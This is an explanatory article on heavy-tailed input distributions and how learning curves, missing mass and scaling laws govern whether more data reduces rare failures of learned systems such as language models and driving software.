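# Heavy-tailed inputs and whether more data reduces the rare failures of learned systems

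## What are heavy-tailed inputs, and what is a rare-event failure?

A learned system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. Language models, the driving software of autonomous cars and many recent weather-forecasting models are learned systems. Their inputs vary enormously in frequency. A self-driving car, for example, follows another car down a dry road far more often than it comes up behind a trailer shedding its load. The distribution of inputs is heavy-tailed when the rare inputs each have negligible probability but together make up a substantial share of the total. Developers usually respond to errors by collecting more examples. Whether this works for rare inputs depends a good deal on how the probability is spread among them and on which examples the developers add.

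Inputs can be sorted into kinds. A kind is a class of situations that a system handles correctly or wrongly as a whole, such as a fact, a word or a traffic situation. The few common kinds form the head of the distribution, and the many rare ones form the tail. No natural boundary separates the two, so anyone who measures the tail has to choose a cut-off. A rare-event failure is an error on a low-probability input, whatever its consequences. Examples include giving the wrong birth date for a minor poet and colliding with an overturned lorry.

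Kinds are an idealisation. In *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, Novikov (2026) builds a general model in which a learner either has or has not mastered each situation, and notes that it leaves out the transfer of skill between situations, interference between skills, and generalisation. Real systems do generalise, so they do not always get a new kind wrong.

### The Zipf distribution

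The standard model of a heavy tail of kinds is the Zipf distribution, which takes its name from the linguist George Kingsley Zipf. Rank the kinds from the most to the least common. The $i$-th kind then has probability

$$p_i = \frac{i^{-a}}{\zeta(a)}, \qquad \zeta(a) = 1 + 2^{-a} + 3^{-a} + \dots$$

where dividing by $\zeta(a)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. With $a = 2$ the tenth kind is 100 times rarer than the first; with $a = 1.2$ it is only about 16 times rarer. An exponent closer to 1 therefore means a heavier tail. If the list of kinds is endless, $a$ has to exceed 1, because otherwise the sum grows without limit. A finite list allows any value.

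A natural contrast is a distribution that decays exponentially, such as one whose probability halves every ten ranks. The first three columns of figures below give the share of probability beyond a given rank. The last column gives the number of kinds of input a system must get right, starting with the most common, to be right on 99.9% of inputs if it fails on all other kinds.

| Distribution over kinds | Beyond rank 10 | Beyond rank 100 | Beyond rank 1,000 | Kinds needed for 99.9% |
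|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, halving every 10 ranks | 50% | 0.1% | effectively 0 | 100 |
| Zipf, $a = 2$ | 5.8% | 0.6% | 0.06% | about 600 |
| Zipf, $a = 1.5$ | 24% | 7.6% | 2.4% | about 590,000 |
| Zipf, $a = 1.2$ | 56% | 36% | 22% | about 570 trillion |

The exponential row and the row for $a = 1.2$ start out much alike, with roughly half the probability outside the top ten. Beyond rank 1,000, the exponential has almost no probability left, while the Zipf distribution still has more than a fifth. Under a Zipf distribution, each tenfold increase in rank divides the remaining probability by about $10^{a-1}$, which is 10 for $a = 2$ but only 1.6 for $a = 1.2$. Reaching 99.9% coverage for $a = 1.2$ would take 570 trillion kinds of input, too many to learn one at a time, so a system facing such a tail would have to generalise.

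The notation for the Zipf exponent $a$ differs in the theoretical papers. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, compares the same two families of distribution and writes the exponent as $\alpha + 1$. Novikov writes it as $1 + \beta$, so Hutter's $\alpha$ and Novikov's $\beta$ both equal $a - 1$.

### Rare kinds and extreme sizes

The term "heavy tail" is also used for single numerical quantities that can take extreme values, such as a day's rainfall or the height of a flood. The distribution of such a quantity has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a level $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. Suppose a quantity exceeds 10 with probability 1%. If its tail is exponential, it exceeds 20 with probability 0.01%. If the chance instead falls as $x^{-2}$, it exceeds 20 with probability 0.25%, which is 25 times the exponential case.

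An input of a rare kind need not be extreme in itself. The 40,000th most common word, for example, is no more extreme than the 40th, but the training data contain it less often. An input of extreme size may belong to a familiar kind, such as a tropical storm that is stronger than any on record. The remedies differ because one example of a missing kind may be enough to fill the gap, but even with a longer record of storms, the next storm can be stronger than any in it.

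### Training, testing and learning curves

Developers fit a system to one set of examples, the training data, and measure its errors on a separate set, the test data, so that it cannot score well just by memorising the training examples. The usual theory assumes independent random sampling, meaning that every training and test example is a separate draw from the distribution the system will face in use. Neural networks mostly learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which makes a very large number of small changes to the network's parameters, each computed from one or a few examples. Heavy-tailed gradient noise, in which occasional changes are very large, is a different subject from heavy-tailed inputs because it concerns the training procedure and not the frequency of inputs.

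A learning curve gives test error as a function of the number of training examples, $n$. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates error to the amount of data, model size or training computation. It is usually a power law, in which error falls in proportion to $n^{-\beta}$ for a fixed $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, doubling the data removes about 7% of the error, and halving the error takes roughly a thousand times as much data. Hutter and Novikov both apply such formulas to the error that more data can remove, after subtracting a floor set by noise or the model's limits.

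People also use the term "learning curve" more loosely, for error plotted against the number of training steps. Novikov insists on keeping the two uses apart, because a claim about a curve's shape means little unless the reader knows what is on the horizontal axis. The two curves are the same, up to a change of scale, when training uses each example only once, which Hutter says is roughly true of the language model GPT-3.

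### How rare failures disappear in an average

Let $p(z)$ be the probability that an input is of kind $z$, and $r(z)$ the error rate on that kind. The average error is

$$R = \sum_z p(z)\, r(z).$$

Xia, Bao and colleagues (2026) trained a system on videos of people on city streets to plan walking routes for robots. In *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation via Scalable Learning*, they use this sum to explain why average scores reveal little about how the system handles rare situations. A kind of situation with a tiny $p(z)$ adds almost nothing to $R$, even if $r(z)$ is at its maximum. Strictly, $r(z)$ for a single kind is 0 or 1, but any category that people can label in practice mixes situations that go well with others that go badly, so its $r(z)$ falls in between.

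Suppose that 100 common kinds make up 99.9% of all inputs, and that 10,000 rare kinds share the remaining 0.1% equally, so each rare kind has a probability of one in ten million. A system handles every common kind correctly and fails on 9,000 of the rare ones. Its average error is 0.1% times 0.9, or 0.09%, so it is 99.91% accurate despite failing on most rare kinds. A test on 10,000 random inputs would contain about ten rare ones, which is enough to estimate the accuracy roughly but would leave nearly all of the 9,000 failing kinds unidentified.

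Whether this matters depends on how much harm the errors do, and the average above counts every error equally. The general theory allows errors to count differently. In Novikov's account, the loss function, which training tries to minimize, represents the damage a wrong answer does, and it can be larger for some errors than for others. If $h(z)$ is the harm of an error on kind $z$, the expected harm is the sum of $p(z)\,r(z)\,h(z)$ over all kinds.

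In the same example, suppose most errors do one unit of harm each, but an error on any of ten failing rare kinds does 100,000 units. Those ten kinds together turn up once in a million inputs. The system makes 900 errors in a million inputs, and the one error from the dangerous group accounts for about 99% of the harm. Repairing all ten kinds would raise the accuracy from 99.91% to 99.9101%. If the 9,000 failing kinds are instead all spellings of obscure place names, 99.91% describes the system fairly and the tail deserves little attention.

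Rarity also differs from difficulty. Xia and colleagues called a video episode rare if its combination of objects, positions and movements put it in the top 5% for unusualness, and hard if the planned path was among the worst 3% on either of two measures of distance from the path the person took. About 24% of the hard episodes were rare, and about 14% of the rare episodes were hard. The two groups were nearly equal in size, so these shares should be closer to each other, and the figures are only a rough guide. Chance would give about 5% in each case. Rare episodes were thus several times as likely as others to be hard, but most were not hard, and most hard episodes were not rare by this measure. Some of a system's worst errors occur in situations it has met often, and scarcity of examples is a poor explanation for those errors.

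### What "more data" can mean

The simplest way to add data is to draw more random samples from the same source. Each kind of input keeps the same frequency, so nearly all the new examples are of common kinds. A kind with a probability of one in ten million still appears on average once in every ten million samples.

Developers can instead collect more varied samples from new places, seasons, languages or users. They need to know that their current source is repetitive, but not which kinds of sample it lacks. For example, Xia and colleagues say that CityWalker, an earlier collection of walking videos from New York, repeats so many scenes that only about 200 hours are effectively useful. Their own collection has about 500 hours from 30 cities in 15 countries. Hours of video are a poor measure of either collection's coverage, because an hour on a familiar street counts the same as an hour in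 a new city.

Targeted data are examples collected or generated because they belong to a kind of input on which the system fails. For that kind of input, a single targeted example can be as useful as ten million random ones, but someone must first discover that the system fails on it. Targeting also breaks the assumption that training and deployment data come from the same distribution. Novikov treats choosing a training distribution that differs from the deployment distribution as a separate problem.

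Xia and colleagues trained the same model further on different additional data, and hard examples reduced error on the tail much more than random ones did. Their tail test consisted of the episodes on which the original model had done worst. Random examples lowered the average path error on those episodes from 0.286 to 0.277 metres. Hard examples lowered it to 0.230 but raised the error over the whole test set from 0.094 to 0.121. A mixture of the two lowered the tail error to 0.217 and gave an overall error of 0.093. Almost any retrained model will improve somewhat on the cases where its predecessor did worst, so the comparison between the additions is more reliable than the improvement over the original model.

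### Where researchers have measured a heavy tail

Words are the oldest and best example of heavy-tailed inputs. In the basic form of Zipf's law, a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, which is an exponent of 1. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) reports exponents of 0.935 for WikiText-2, which has about two million words and other text units, and 0.944 for OpenWebText, which has about two billion. Exponents below 1 are possible because both vocabularies are finite, with 33,277 and 50,257 entries. A Zipf distribution with the exponent and vocabulary size of WikiText-2 has about 40% of its probability beyond rank 1,000.

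A single exponent describes the middle of the ranking better than its ends. Berman and Stapleton (2026), in *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers*, note that the frequencies of the few most common words lie above the curve, and that frequencies at the rare end depart from it because of sampling effects, specialised vocabulary and words that occur exactly once. They also find that the usual method of splitting text into tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes, brings token frequencies closer to Zipf's law as it merges more fragments.

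In very large collections of text, the bend at the rare end is systematic. According to *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024), a curve made of two power laws fits word frequencies better than other two-parameter extensions of Zipf's law. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) gives the exponents as about 1 for common words and closer to 2 for rare ones, though the second value varies between collections. A forecast about rare inputs that used the exponent for common words would therefore treat the far tail of vocabulary as much heavier than it is.

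There are fewer measurements outside vocabulary. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) reports an exponent of 1.23 for 65,026 scholarly concepts. *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (2025) reports a Zipf-like pattern in two standard biomedical vocabularies, one for signs of disease and one for gene functions. A small number of terms have many annotations, and a large number have few or none.

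Researchers more often assume that traffic and street scenes have a heavy tail than measure it. A program can count words directly, but a researcher has to decide what counts as one kind of situation. Two cyclists in the rain may be one kind or a dozen, depending on how finely the researcher divides the scene, and a finer division produces more rare kinds from the same recordings. Xia and colleagues observe that studies of the tail in navigation and driving commonly start from a predefined list of corner cases. Such a list contains situations that somebody expects to be difficult, but not the frequencies needed to estimate $a$.

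## How fast do errors fall if each kind of case must be seen once?

The simplest theory of rare errors assumes that a system gets a kind of input wrong until its training data contain one example of it, and right from then on. Hutter built his model of learning curves on this assumption. His learner keeps a table of the correct label for each kind of input in the training data. It looks up each new input's kind in the table and makes an error only if that kind is missing.

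The expected error of this learner is therefore the missing mass, the probability that the next input is of a kind absent from the data so far. Ecologists worked on the same mathematical problem before machine learning existed, when they wanted to know how likely the next animal they caught was to belong to a species they had not yet recorded.

### The error formula and its rate

Suppose that kind $i$ has probability $p_i$ and that the training set consists of $n$ independent examples. A single example is of some other kind with probability $1-p_i$, so all $n$ examples miss kind $i$ with probability $(1-p_i)^n$. The learner errs on kind $i$ if the training data miss it and the next input is of that kind. Adding up over all kinds gives the expected error:

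$$E_n = \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^n .$$

Very common and very rare kinds both add little to this sum. A kind with probability $10/n$ is missing from only about one in 20,000 training sets. A kind with probability $1/(1000n)$ is almost certainly missing, but the next input is hardly ever of that kind. A kind adds the most when its probability is $1/(n+1)$, contributing about $1/(en)$, where $e \approx 2.718$.

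Under a Zipf distribution $p_i = c\,i^{-a}$, with $c = 1/\zeta(a)$, the probability drops to $1/n$ at rank $k = (cn)^{1/a}$. As a rough approximation, the learner has seen every kind up to rank $k$ and none beyond it. The kinds beyond rank $k$ have a total probability of about $\frac{c}{a-1}k^{-(a-1)}$, and substituting for $k$ gives

$$E_n \propto n^{-(a-1)/a}.$$

Hutter replaces the sum with an integral, which gives the same exponent and also the constant. For probabilities that add up to one, the result is

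$$E_n \approx \frac{c^{1/a}}{a}\,\Gamma\!\left(1-\tfrac{1}{a}\right) n^{-(a-1)/a},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions.

When $a = 2$, $p_i = 6/(\pi^2 i^2)$ and the error is about $0.69/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.7% after 10,000 examples and 0.07% after a million. (Hutter's constant for this exponent is 0.886 because his approximation uses probabilities of $1/i^2$, which add up to 1.64.) After a million examples, the learner has seen about 1,400 kinds, and the rest of the examples were repeats. Roughly one input in 1,450 is then of a new kind.

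| Distribution over kinds | Error falls as | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to divide it by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential tail | $n^{-1}$ | 2 times | 10 times |
| Zipf, $a = 2$ | $n^{-0.5}$ | 4 times | 100 times |
| Zipf, $a = 1.5$ | $n^{-0.33}$ | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| Zipf, $a = 1.25$ | $n^{-0.2}$ | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| Zipf, $a = 1.1$ | $n^{-0.09}$ | about 2,000 times | 100 billion times |

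For the exponent of 1.23 that Smith and colleagues measured among scholarly concepts, halving the error would take about 41 times as much data.

Hutter was interested in the model because theory did not match experiment. Standard statistics gives errors that fall as $n^{-1/2}$ or $n^{-1}$ for models with a fixed number of parameters, but the errors of large neural networks fall more slowly, with exponents below 1/2. He conjectures that any explanation has to involve data of unlimited complexity. In his model, the exponent is below 1/2 whenever $a$ is below 2.

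Hutter says that kinds with probabilities near $1/n$ dominate the error. This is a fair description when $a = 2$, since kinds within a factor of ten of $1/n$ account for about 65% of the error. But when $a = 1.1$, about 84% of the error comes from kinds with probabilities below $1/(10n)$. This does not affect the rate at which errors fall, because the whole pattern shifts towards rarer kinds in proportion to $n$.

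### One rare kind and the whole tail

Whether more data removes rare failures depends on whether we mean one particular failure or all of them together. If one kind of case has a probability of one in a million, the chance that the training data lack it is 37% after a million random examples, 0.7% after five million and 0.005% after ten million. In general, about $4.6/p$ examples give a 99% chance of including a kind of case with probability $p$ at least once. That may be a lot of data, but a developer can calculate the amount in advance.

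The learner's total error over the tail falls far more slowly than its chance of missing that one kind. Between one million and five million examples, the chance of missing that kind falls by a factor of 55, while the total error falls by a factor of 2.2 if $a = 2$ and 1.16 if $a = 1.1$.

Suppose we sort the kinds of case into bands that each span a factor of two in probability. Each doubling of the data lets the learner see the kinds in about one more band. Each kind in the next band is half as likely, but under a Zipf distribution the band contains $2^{1/a}$ times as many kinds. For $a = 2$ that is 1.41 times as many, so the band's total probability is 71% of the previous one. For $a = 1.1$ it is 1.88 times as many, which nearly offsets the lower probability of each kind, and the total is 94% of the previous one.

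In this model, the learner never fails again on a kind of case it has mastered. The errors that remain after more training are therefore on kinds it has always gotten wrong, and the more data it has seen, the rarer these kinds are on average.

Suppose a tester records 100 errors by a learner trained on a million examples, and the developers then add four million more random examples. If every recorded error was on a kind of case with a probability of one in a million, the new data would repair about 98 of them. Under a Zipf distribution, it would repair about 55 for $a = 2$, 28 for $a = 1.25$ and 14 for $a = 1.1$. It repairs fewer because, in a heavy tail, most of the recorded errors are on kinds far rarer than one in a million, and four million examples are too few to include most of those kinds.

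### Finite lists, light tails and general bounds

If there are only $m$ kinds, all equally likely, the error after $n$ examples is about $e^{-n/m}$. With 1,000 kinds, it is 37% after 1,000 examples and 0.005% after 10,000. If the kinds differ in probability, the error is a sum of exponentials, one for each kind. The terms for common kinds shrink faster than those for rare kinds, and the sum can look like a power law for a long time. Eventually only the terms for the rarest kinds matter, and the error falls exponentially.

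Hutter found this pattern in the first 20,469 words of a book, where more than half of the distinct words occurred only once. The learning curve was close to a power law at first and then dropped below it. It dropped because he treated the word frequencies in the file as the true probabilities, so no other word could appear. Adding a second book would introduce new words, and the error would fall more slowly.

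A distribution over infinitely many kinds can also have a light tail. If $p_i$ is proportional to $e^{-\gamma i}$, the error is about $1/(\gamma n)$. When the probability halves every ten ranks, this is about $14/n$, or 0.0014% after a million examples, compared with 0.07% for the Zipf distribution with $a = 2$. Each factor-of-two band of probability contains ten kinds, so each band has half the total probability of the previous one. Hutter also shows that with infinitely many kinds, however light the tail, the error is of order $1/n$ or more at arbitrarily large values of $n$.

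Developers seldom know how likely each kind is, but *The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2018) proves a bound that holds for every distribution. With $m$ kinds and $n$ examples, the expected missing mass is at most $e^{-n/m}$ if $n \le m$, and at most $m/(en)$ if $n$ is larger. With a million kinds and ten million examples, the bound is 3.7%, whereas the error would be 0.005% if all kinds were equally likely. The bound is higher because it covers the worst distribution, which has one common kind and $m-1$ rare ones with probabilities just above $1/(n+1)$. Kinds with about that probability add the most to the expected missing mass, because rarer kinds come up less often and more common ones are more likely to have been seen already.

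For an endless list, the bound depends on the plateau length, Berend and Kontorovich's term for the largest number of kinds whose probabilities lie within a factor of two of each other. The missing mass is at most a constant times the plateau length divided by $n$. The plateau length is ten for the exponential example, which confirms the $1/n$ rate. For a Zipf distribution it is infinite, because the number of kinds within a factor of two of each other keeps growing as the kinds get rarer, so the bound gives no information.

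Berend and Kontorovich also prove that no general bound could fill this gap. The expected missing mass always goes to zero as $n$ grows, but for any sequence that decreases to zero, some distribution keeps it above that sequence. For some distributions, each further halving of the error requires at least squaring the number of examples. Any claim that more data will reduce errors at a given rate therefore depends on an assumption about the tail. Statisticians can estimate the current missing mass from the share of singletons in the data, although *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2018) gives a new proof that no estimator has a relative error that goes to zero for every distribution.

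### Noisy labels and ragged curves

The table-keeping learner stores one label per kind, which is not enough if labels contain mistakes or the outcome is partly random. Hutter therefore also analyses a learner that averages all the labels it has seen for a kind. Its loss cannot fall below a certain level, however much data it sees, because the labels themselves vary.

Above the floor, the loss from unseen kinds falls at the same rate as before, but there is also loss from kinds the learner has seen too few times to average out the noise. With squared error, Zipf-distributed data still give the exponent $(a-1)/a$, while the loss for a finite list of kinds no longer decays exponentially and approaches the floor only as $1/n$. Absolute error adds a term that falls as $n^{-1/2}$, which is the larger term when $a$ is above 2. Noise therefore changes little in the heavy-tailed case, because the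 loss from unseen kinds was already the slowest to fall.

A measured learning curve can look noisy even when the theory holds exactly. The learner is either right or wrong on each new input, so if the expected error is $\mu$, the standard deviation of a single result is about $\sqrt{\mu}$. For an expected error of 0.07%, the standard deviation is about 2.6%, nearly 40 times the mean. Averaging all the errors since the start of training gives a much smoother curve. The standard deviation of this running average, relative to its mean, shrinks as $n^{-1/(2a)}$, and Hutter concludes that a single long training run is then enough.

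The running average is higher than the system's current error because it includes early errors. For Zipf-distributed data, it is $a$ times the current error, or twice as high when $a = 2$.

The raggedness comes mostly from the testing. The missing mass hardly differs between training sets of the same size. With $a = 2$ and a million examples, its standard deviation is about 2% of its mean. Two developers who drew separate random samples of that size would get nearly the same error rate, although their systems would miss partly different kinds of case.

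### The quantization model

Neural networks do not store cases in a table, and they seldom learn a skill from one example. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) adapt the counting argument to networks in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that a prediction task consists of indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, such as recalling a fact or continuing a numbered list. They also assume that a network has either learned a quantum or not, that it learns the most frequently used quanta first, and that the frequencies follow a Zipf distribution.

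If each input depends on at most one quantum, a network that has learned the $k$ most frequent quanta has an excess loss proportional to $k^{-(a-1)}$. If learning a quantum takes $\tau$ examples that use it, the last quantum learned from $n$ examples is the one with $n p_k = \tau$. So $k$ is proportional to $(n/\tau)^{1/a}$, and the excess loss is proportional to $(n/\tau)^{-(a-1)/a}$. The exponent is the same as in the one-example model. With $\tau = 100$, reaching any given error takes 100 times as much data as with $\tau = 1$, but for $a = 2$, halving the error still takes four times as much data.

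The theory also predicts that if every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the excess loss falls in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power $-(a-1)$. For $a = 1.25$, halving this loss would take 16 times as many parameters but 32 times as much data. A shortage of either would limit the number of quanta the network can learn.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the theory to networks trained on several passes over a limited corpus. Under its assumption that repetition creates no new rare skills, only the amount of distinct data counts towards $n$.

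#### Tests by Michaud and colleagues

Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on an artificial task with 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a Zipf distribution with $a = 1.4$. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. The networks learned each subtask fairly suddenly, roughly from most to least frequent. The average loss still fell smoothly because they learned different subtasks at different times.

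The number of subtasks learned grew with the amount of data about as predicted, but the exponents of the loss often differed from the theory. With heavier tails, the loss fell substantially faster with more data than the predicted exponent, $(a-1)/a$, implies. Michaud and colleagues suspect this is because they stopped training before the networks had learned every subtask the data allowed. The loss also fell faster with training steps, with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29. The researchers had assumed that a subtask half as frequent would take twice as long to learn, but it took less than twice as long.

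The evidence is much weaker for real language. In Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes, loss fell as a power of model size with an exponent of 0.083, which would imply $a \approx 1.083$. Michaud and colleagues then looked for quanta directly by taking 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouping those that would push its parameters in similar directions during training. From the group sizes, they estimated $a \approx 1.24$, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. On the artificial task, where the true exponent was 1.4, the same method gave 1.1.

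The two values for language are statistically compatible but give very different forecasts. Halving the excess loss takes about 36 times as much data if $a = 1.24$ and about 8,500 times as much if $a = 1.083$. The method is far too imprecise for estimating how much data a language model needs.

Most tokens in the Pythia tests improved gradually over several model sizes instead of all at once. This fits the theory if such tokens depend on many quanta, but Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. They also compared the exponents for data and model size in earlier studies, and found the results too messy to support or contradict their theory.

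#### What later work found

Later work supports the claim that skills are learned suddenly more than the claim that frequency alone determines the order in which they are learned. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites research that split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs hidden by the average. It also cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the quantization model usually treats skills as independent, and that the quanta found in trained networks often don't match any skill a person can recognise. If a rare skill builds on others, its own frequency is not enough to predict when a network will learn it.

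*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model gives accurate exponents for model size but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps. It proposes a "Domino" model, in which a network learns skills strictly one after another. With some optimizers (the procedures that adjust a network's parameters), the time to reach the $k$-th skill then grows in proportion to $k$ instead of $k^a$. For $a = 1.25$, halving the loss would take 16 times as many steps instead of 32. For $a = 1$, both the Domino model and the quantization model wrongly predict no improvement from larger networks.

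A more basic dispute is whether the Zipf exponent $a$ determines a language model's learning curve at all. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, trained networks on artificial sequences generated by layers of grammar-like rules, some much rarer than others. When the networks learned to classify whole sequences, the error fell with exponent $(a-1)/a$, as in Hutter's model, after an initial phase that could be very long. When they learned to predict the next token, as language models do, the long-run exponent depended only on the layered structure, though $a$ still affected the details of the curve and the loss at which it levelled off.

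Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the exponent for data without a list of skills. They use two measurable properties of text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance between them, and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. The formula has no adjustable parameters, and they report that it closely matches the results of language models they trained on two collections of text. This is a more demanding test than any the quantization model has passed on real language.

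Zipf's law is still relevant to scaling. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives scaling laws from it through the growth of vocabulary in longer texts and the growth of the information they contain. Each step needs a separate assumption, so a Zipf distribution of words does not by itself determine the scaling exponent. The quantization model remains in use as a simple starting point. For example, *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) applies the theory, without testing it, to explain why a more expressive type of language model should learn more efficiently.

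### What the counting model assumes

Hutter's learner gains nothing from examples of similar kinds. A system that has seen a thousand overturned vans may well recognise an overturned lorry, so its error can be lower than the missing mass. Its error can also be higher if one example of a kind is not enough to learn it. Hutter calls his model "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model", although he believes it captures a true reason for the observed scaling laws.

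To allow for generalisation, he considers dividing inputs in advance into cells of sufficiently similar cases. Each cell would then act as a kind, and the analysis would nearly apply. He thinks it more plausible that the right division depends on the amount of data, which would change the rate at which errors fall.

In the formula, $n$ counts independent draws, so it can be much smaller than the number of examples in a repetitive data set.

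The probabilities also have to stay the same between training and use. Suppose one input in a thousand concerns something that did not exist when the developers collected the data, such as a new road layout or a newly elected official. A learner that cannot generalise will get all of these wrong, and no amount of old data will bring its error below 0.1%. In the example with $a = 2$, errors on old kinds fall to that level after about half a million examples. After that, most of the remaining errors are on new kinds, and collecting recent data would help more than collecting more old data.

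## When is learning slower or faster than counting examples suggests?

In the counting model, a rare kind of input takes no more examples to learn than a common one. Hutter's learner needs one example of each kind, and a network in the quantization model needs some fixed number. Learning is slower if rarer kinds need more examples each. It is faster if a system can handle a kind of input it has never seen by having learned its parts from other kinds.

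### Noise from common inputs

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* that SGD learns rare inputs more slowly because common inputs keep disturbing it. They published the argument on the website of Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

In their example, 90% of inputs are of one common kind, and the other 10% are spread over many rare kinds under a Zipf distribution. The common input has two correct labels, and each training example shows one of them at random. Driving data are often like this, because a driver could safely slow down or keep going, but the recording shows only one choice. Each rare input has a single correct label. These labels can be random, so that knowing some of them doesn't help predict the others.

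The network has one hidden layer, and each input is a vector of $d$ numbers. All but one of the hidden units handle a group of rare inputs each, and every input in a group has its own direction in the $d$-dimensional space. To learn a rare input's label, the unit needs a positive or negative weight in that direction. SGD processes one example per step, so $T$ steps use $T$ examples.

A rare input with probability $p$ appears about $pT$ times in $T$ steps. Its label is always the same, so each appearance pushes the weight in the right direction. The total push, or signal, is therefore proportional to $pT$.

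The noise comes from the common input. Suppose this input has two equally likely labels and the network already gives each a probability of 50%, the best possible prediction. Each example still shows only one label, so the update pushes the network towards that label. These pushes average out to zero, but like the steps of a random walk, $T$ of them add up to about $\sqrt{T}$. Only a fraction of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of each push lies along a particular rare input, so the noise in that direction is about $\sqrt{T/d}$.

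The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

$$\frac{pT}{\sqrt{T/d}} = p\sqrt{Td}.$$

The network learns the rare input reliably only if this ratio is at least about 1, which requires $T$ to be at least of order $1/(dp^2)$.

The rare input appears about $1/(dp)$ times in that many steps. With $d = 1{,}000$, a one-in-a-million input has to appear about 1,000 times, and an input ten times rarer has to appear about 10,000 times. If $p$ is above $1/d$, the formula gives less than one appearance, and the ordinary counting limit applies. The slowdown therefore begins only when the network reaches inputs rarer than $1/d$.

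After $T$ examples, the network has learned the kinds with probabilities above about $1/\sqrt{dT}$, whereas the table-keeping learner has learned those above about $1/T$. Under a Zipf distribution, with $d$ fixed, the network has reached a rank proportional to $T^{1/(2a)}$. The kinds beyond that rank have a total probability proportional to

$$T^{-(a-1)/(2a)}.$$

This exponent is half that of the counting model, so the factor by which the data must grow to halve the error is squared.

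| Zipf exponent | Counting model: error falls as | Data needed to halve the error | With noise from common inputs: error falls as | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 2$ | $n^{-0.5}$ | 4 times | $n^{-0.25}$ | 16 times |
| $a = 1.5$ | $n^{-0.33}$ | 8 times | $n^{-0.17}$ | 64 times |
| $a = 1.25$ | $n^{-0.2}$ | 32 times | $n^{-0.1}$ | about 1,000 times |
| $a = 1.1$ | $n^{-0.09}$ | about 2,000 times | $n^{-0.045}$ | about 4 million times |

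### Does the noise argument apply to real training?

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua estimate orders of magnitude. They do not prove a theorem about how training proceeds or report an experiment. Their article ends by recommending Mobileye's own method of avoiding the problem, so the company has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The calculation is simple enough to check, but some of the accompanying claims are overstated.

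In the example given with the claim that heavy tails and ambiguous labels create "fundamental information-theoretic limits", any slowdown comes from how SGD uses the data. The data contain the necessary information, because a learner with a lookup table would know the label of a rare input after seeing it once, however rare the input was.

The noise may also fade during training. In the network that solves the task, the common input switches off the hidden units for rare inputs, and a unit of this type gets no update from an input that switches it off. So the common input can disturb these units only until they specialise. How long that takes depends on the whole course of training, which the argument does not cover. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that the problem is worse in deep networks, where noise passes through many layers, but they give no calculation for this either.

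#### Batches and adaptive optimizers

In practice, developers average the updates from a batch of examples at each step. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that this changes little, and their formula supports this. With batches of $B$ examples, the noise per step shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{B}$, and the ratio after $T$ steps becomes $p\sqrt{TBd}$. Since $TB$ is the total number of examples, larger batches reduce the number of steps needed but not the amount of data.

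The halved exponent for plain SGD may not carry over to adaptive optimizers such as AdamW, which divides each parameter's updates by a running measure of their recent size. If that measure stayed constant, it would scale signal and noise equally and leave their ratio unchanged, but in a real network it changes during training and differs between parameters. The Domino model also suggests that the choice of optimizer affects how quickly a network learns rare skills.

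#### The Chinchilla exponent

As evidence from practice, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua cite the Chinchilla scaling law for language models. They give its data exponent as less than 0.1 and calculate that, at 0.1, reducing the error a hundredfold would take $10^{20}$ times as much data. But Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the work that introduced the law, report an exponent of 0.28:

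$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

Here $L$ is the average loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. With this exponent, halving the part of the loss that depends on data takes about 12 times as much data, compared with about 1,000 times for an exponent of 0.1. Reducing it a hundredfold takes about 14 million times as much. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fits a higher exponent of 0.35 for C4, a large collection of web text.

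The value below 0.1 may come from an earlier scaling law by Kaplan and colleagues. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the exponents in the two laws have the same role but different values because the formulas differ in form.

Even with the right exponent, a forecast for 14 million times as much data would be unreliable. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to smaller training runs, and its predictions for larger runs got worse as the gap in computation widened. The formula also describes the loss averaged over all tokens, not the share of inputs that a model gets wrong.

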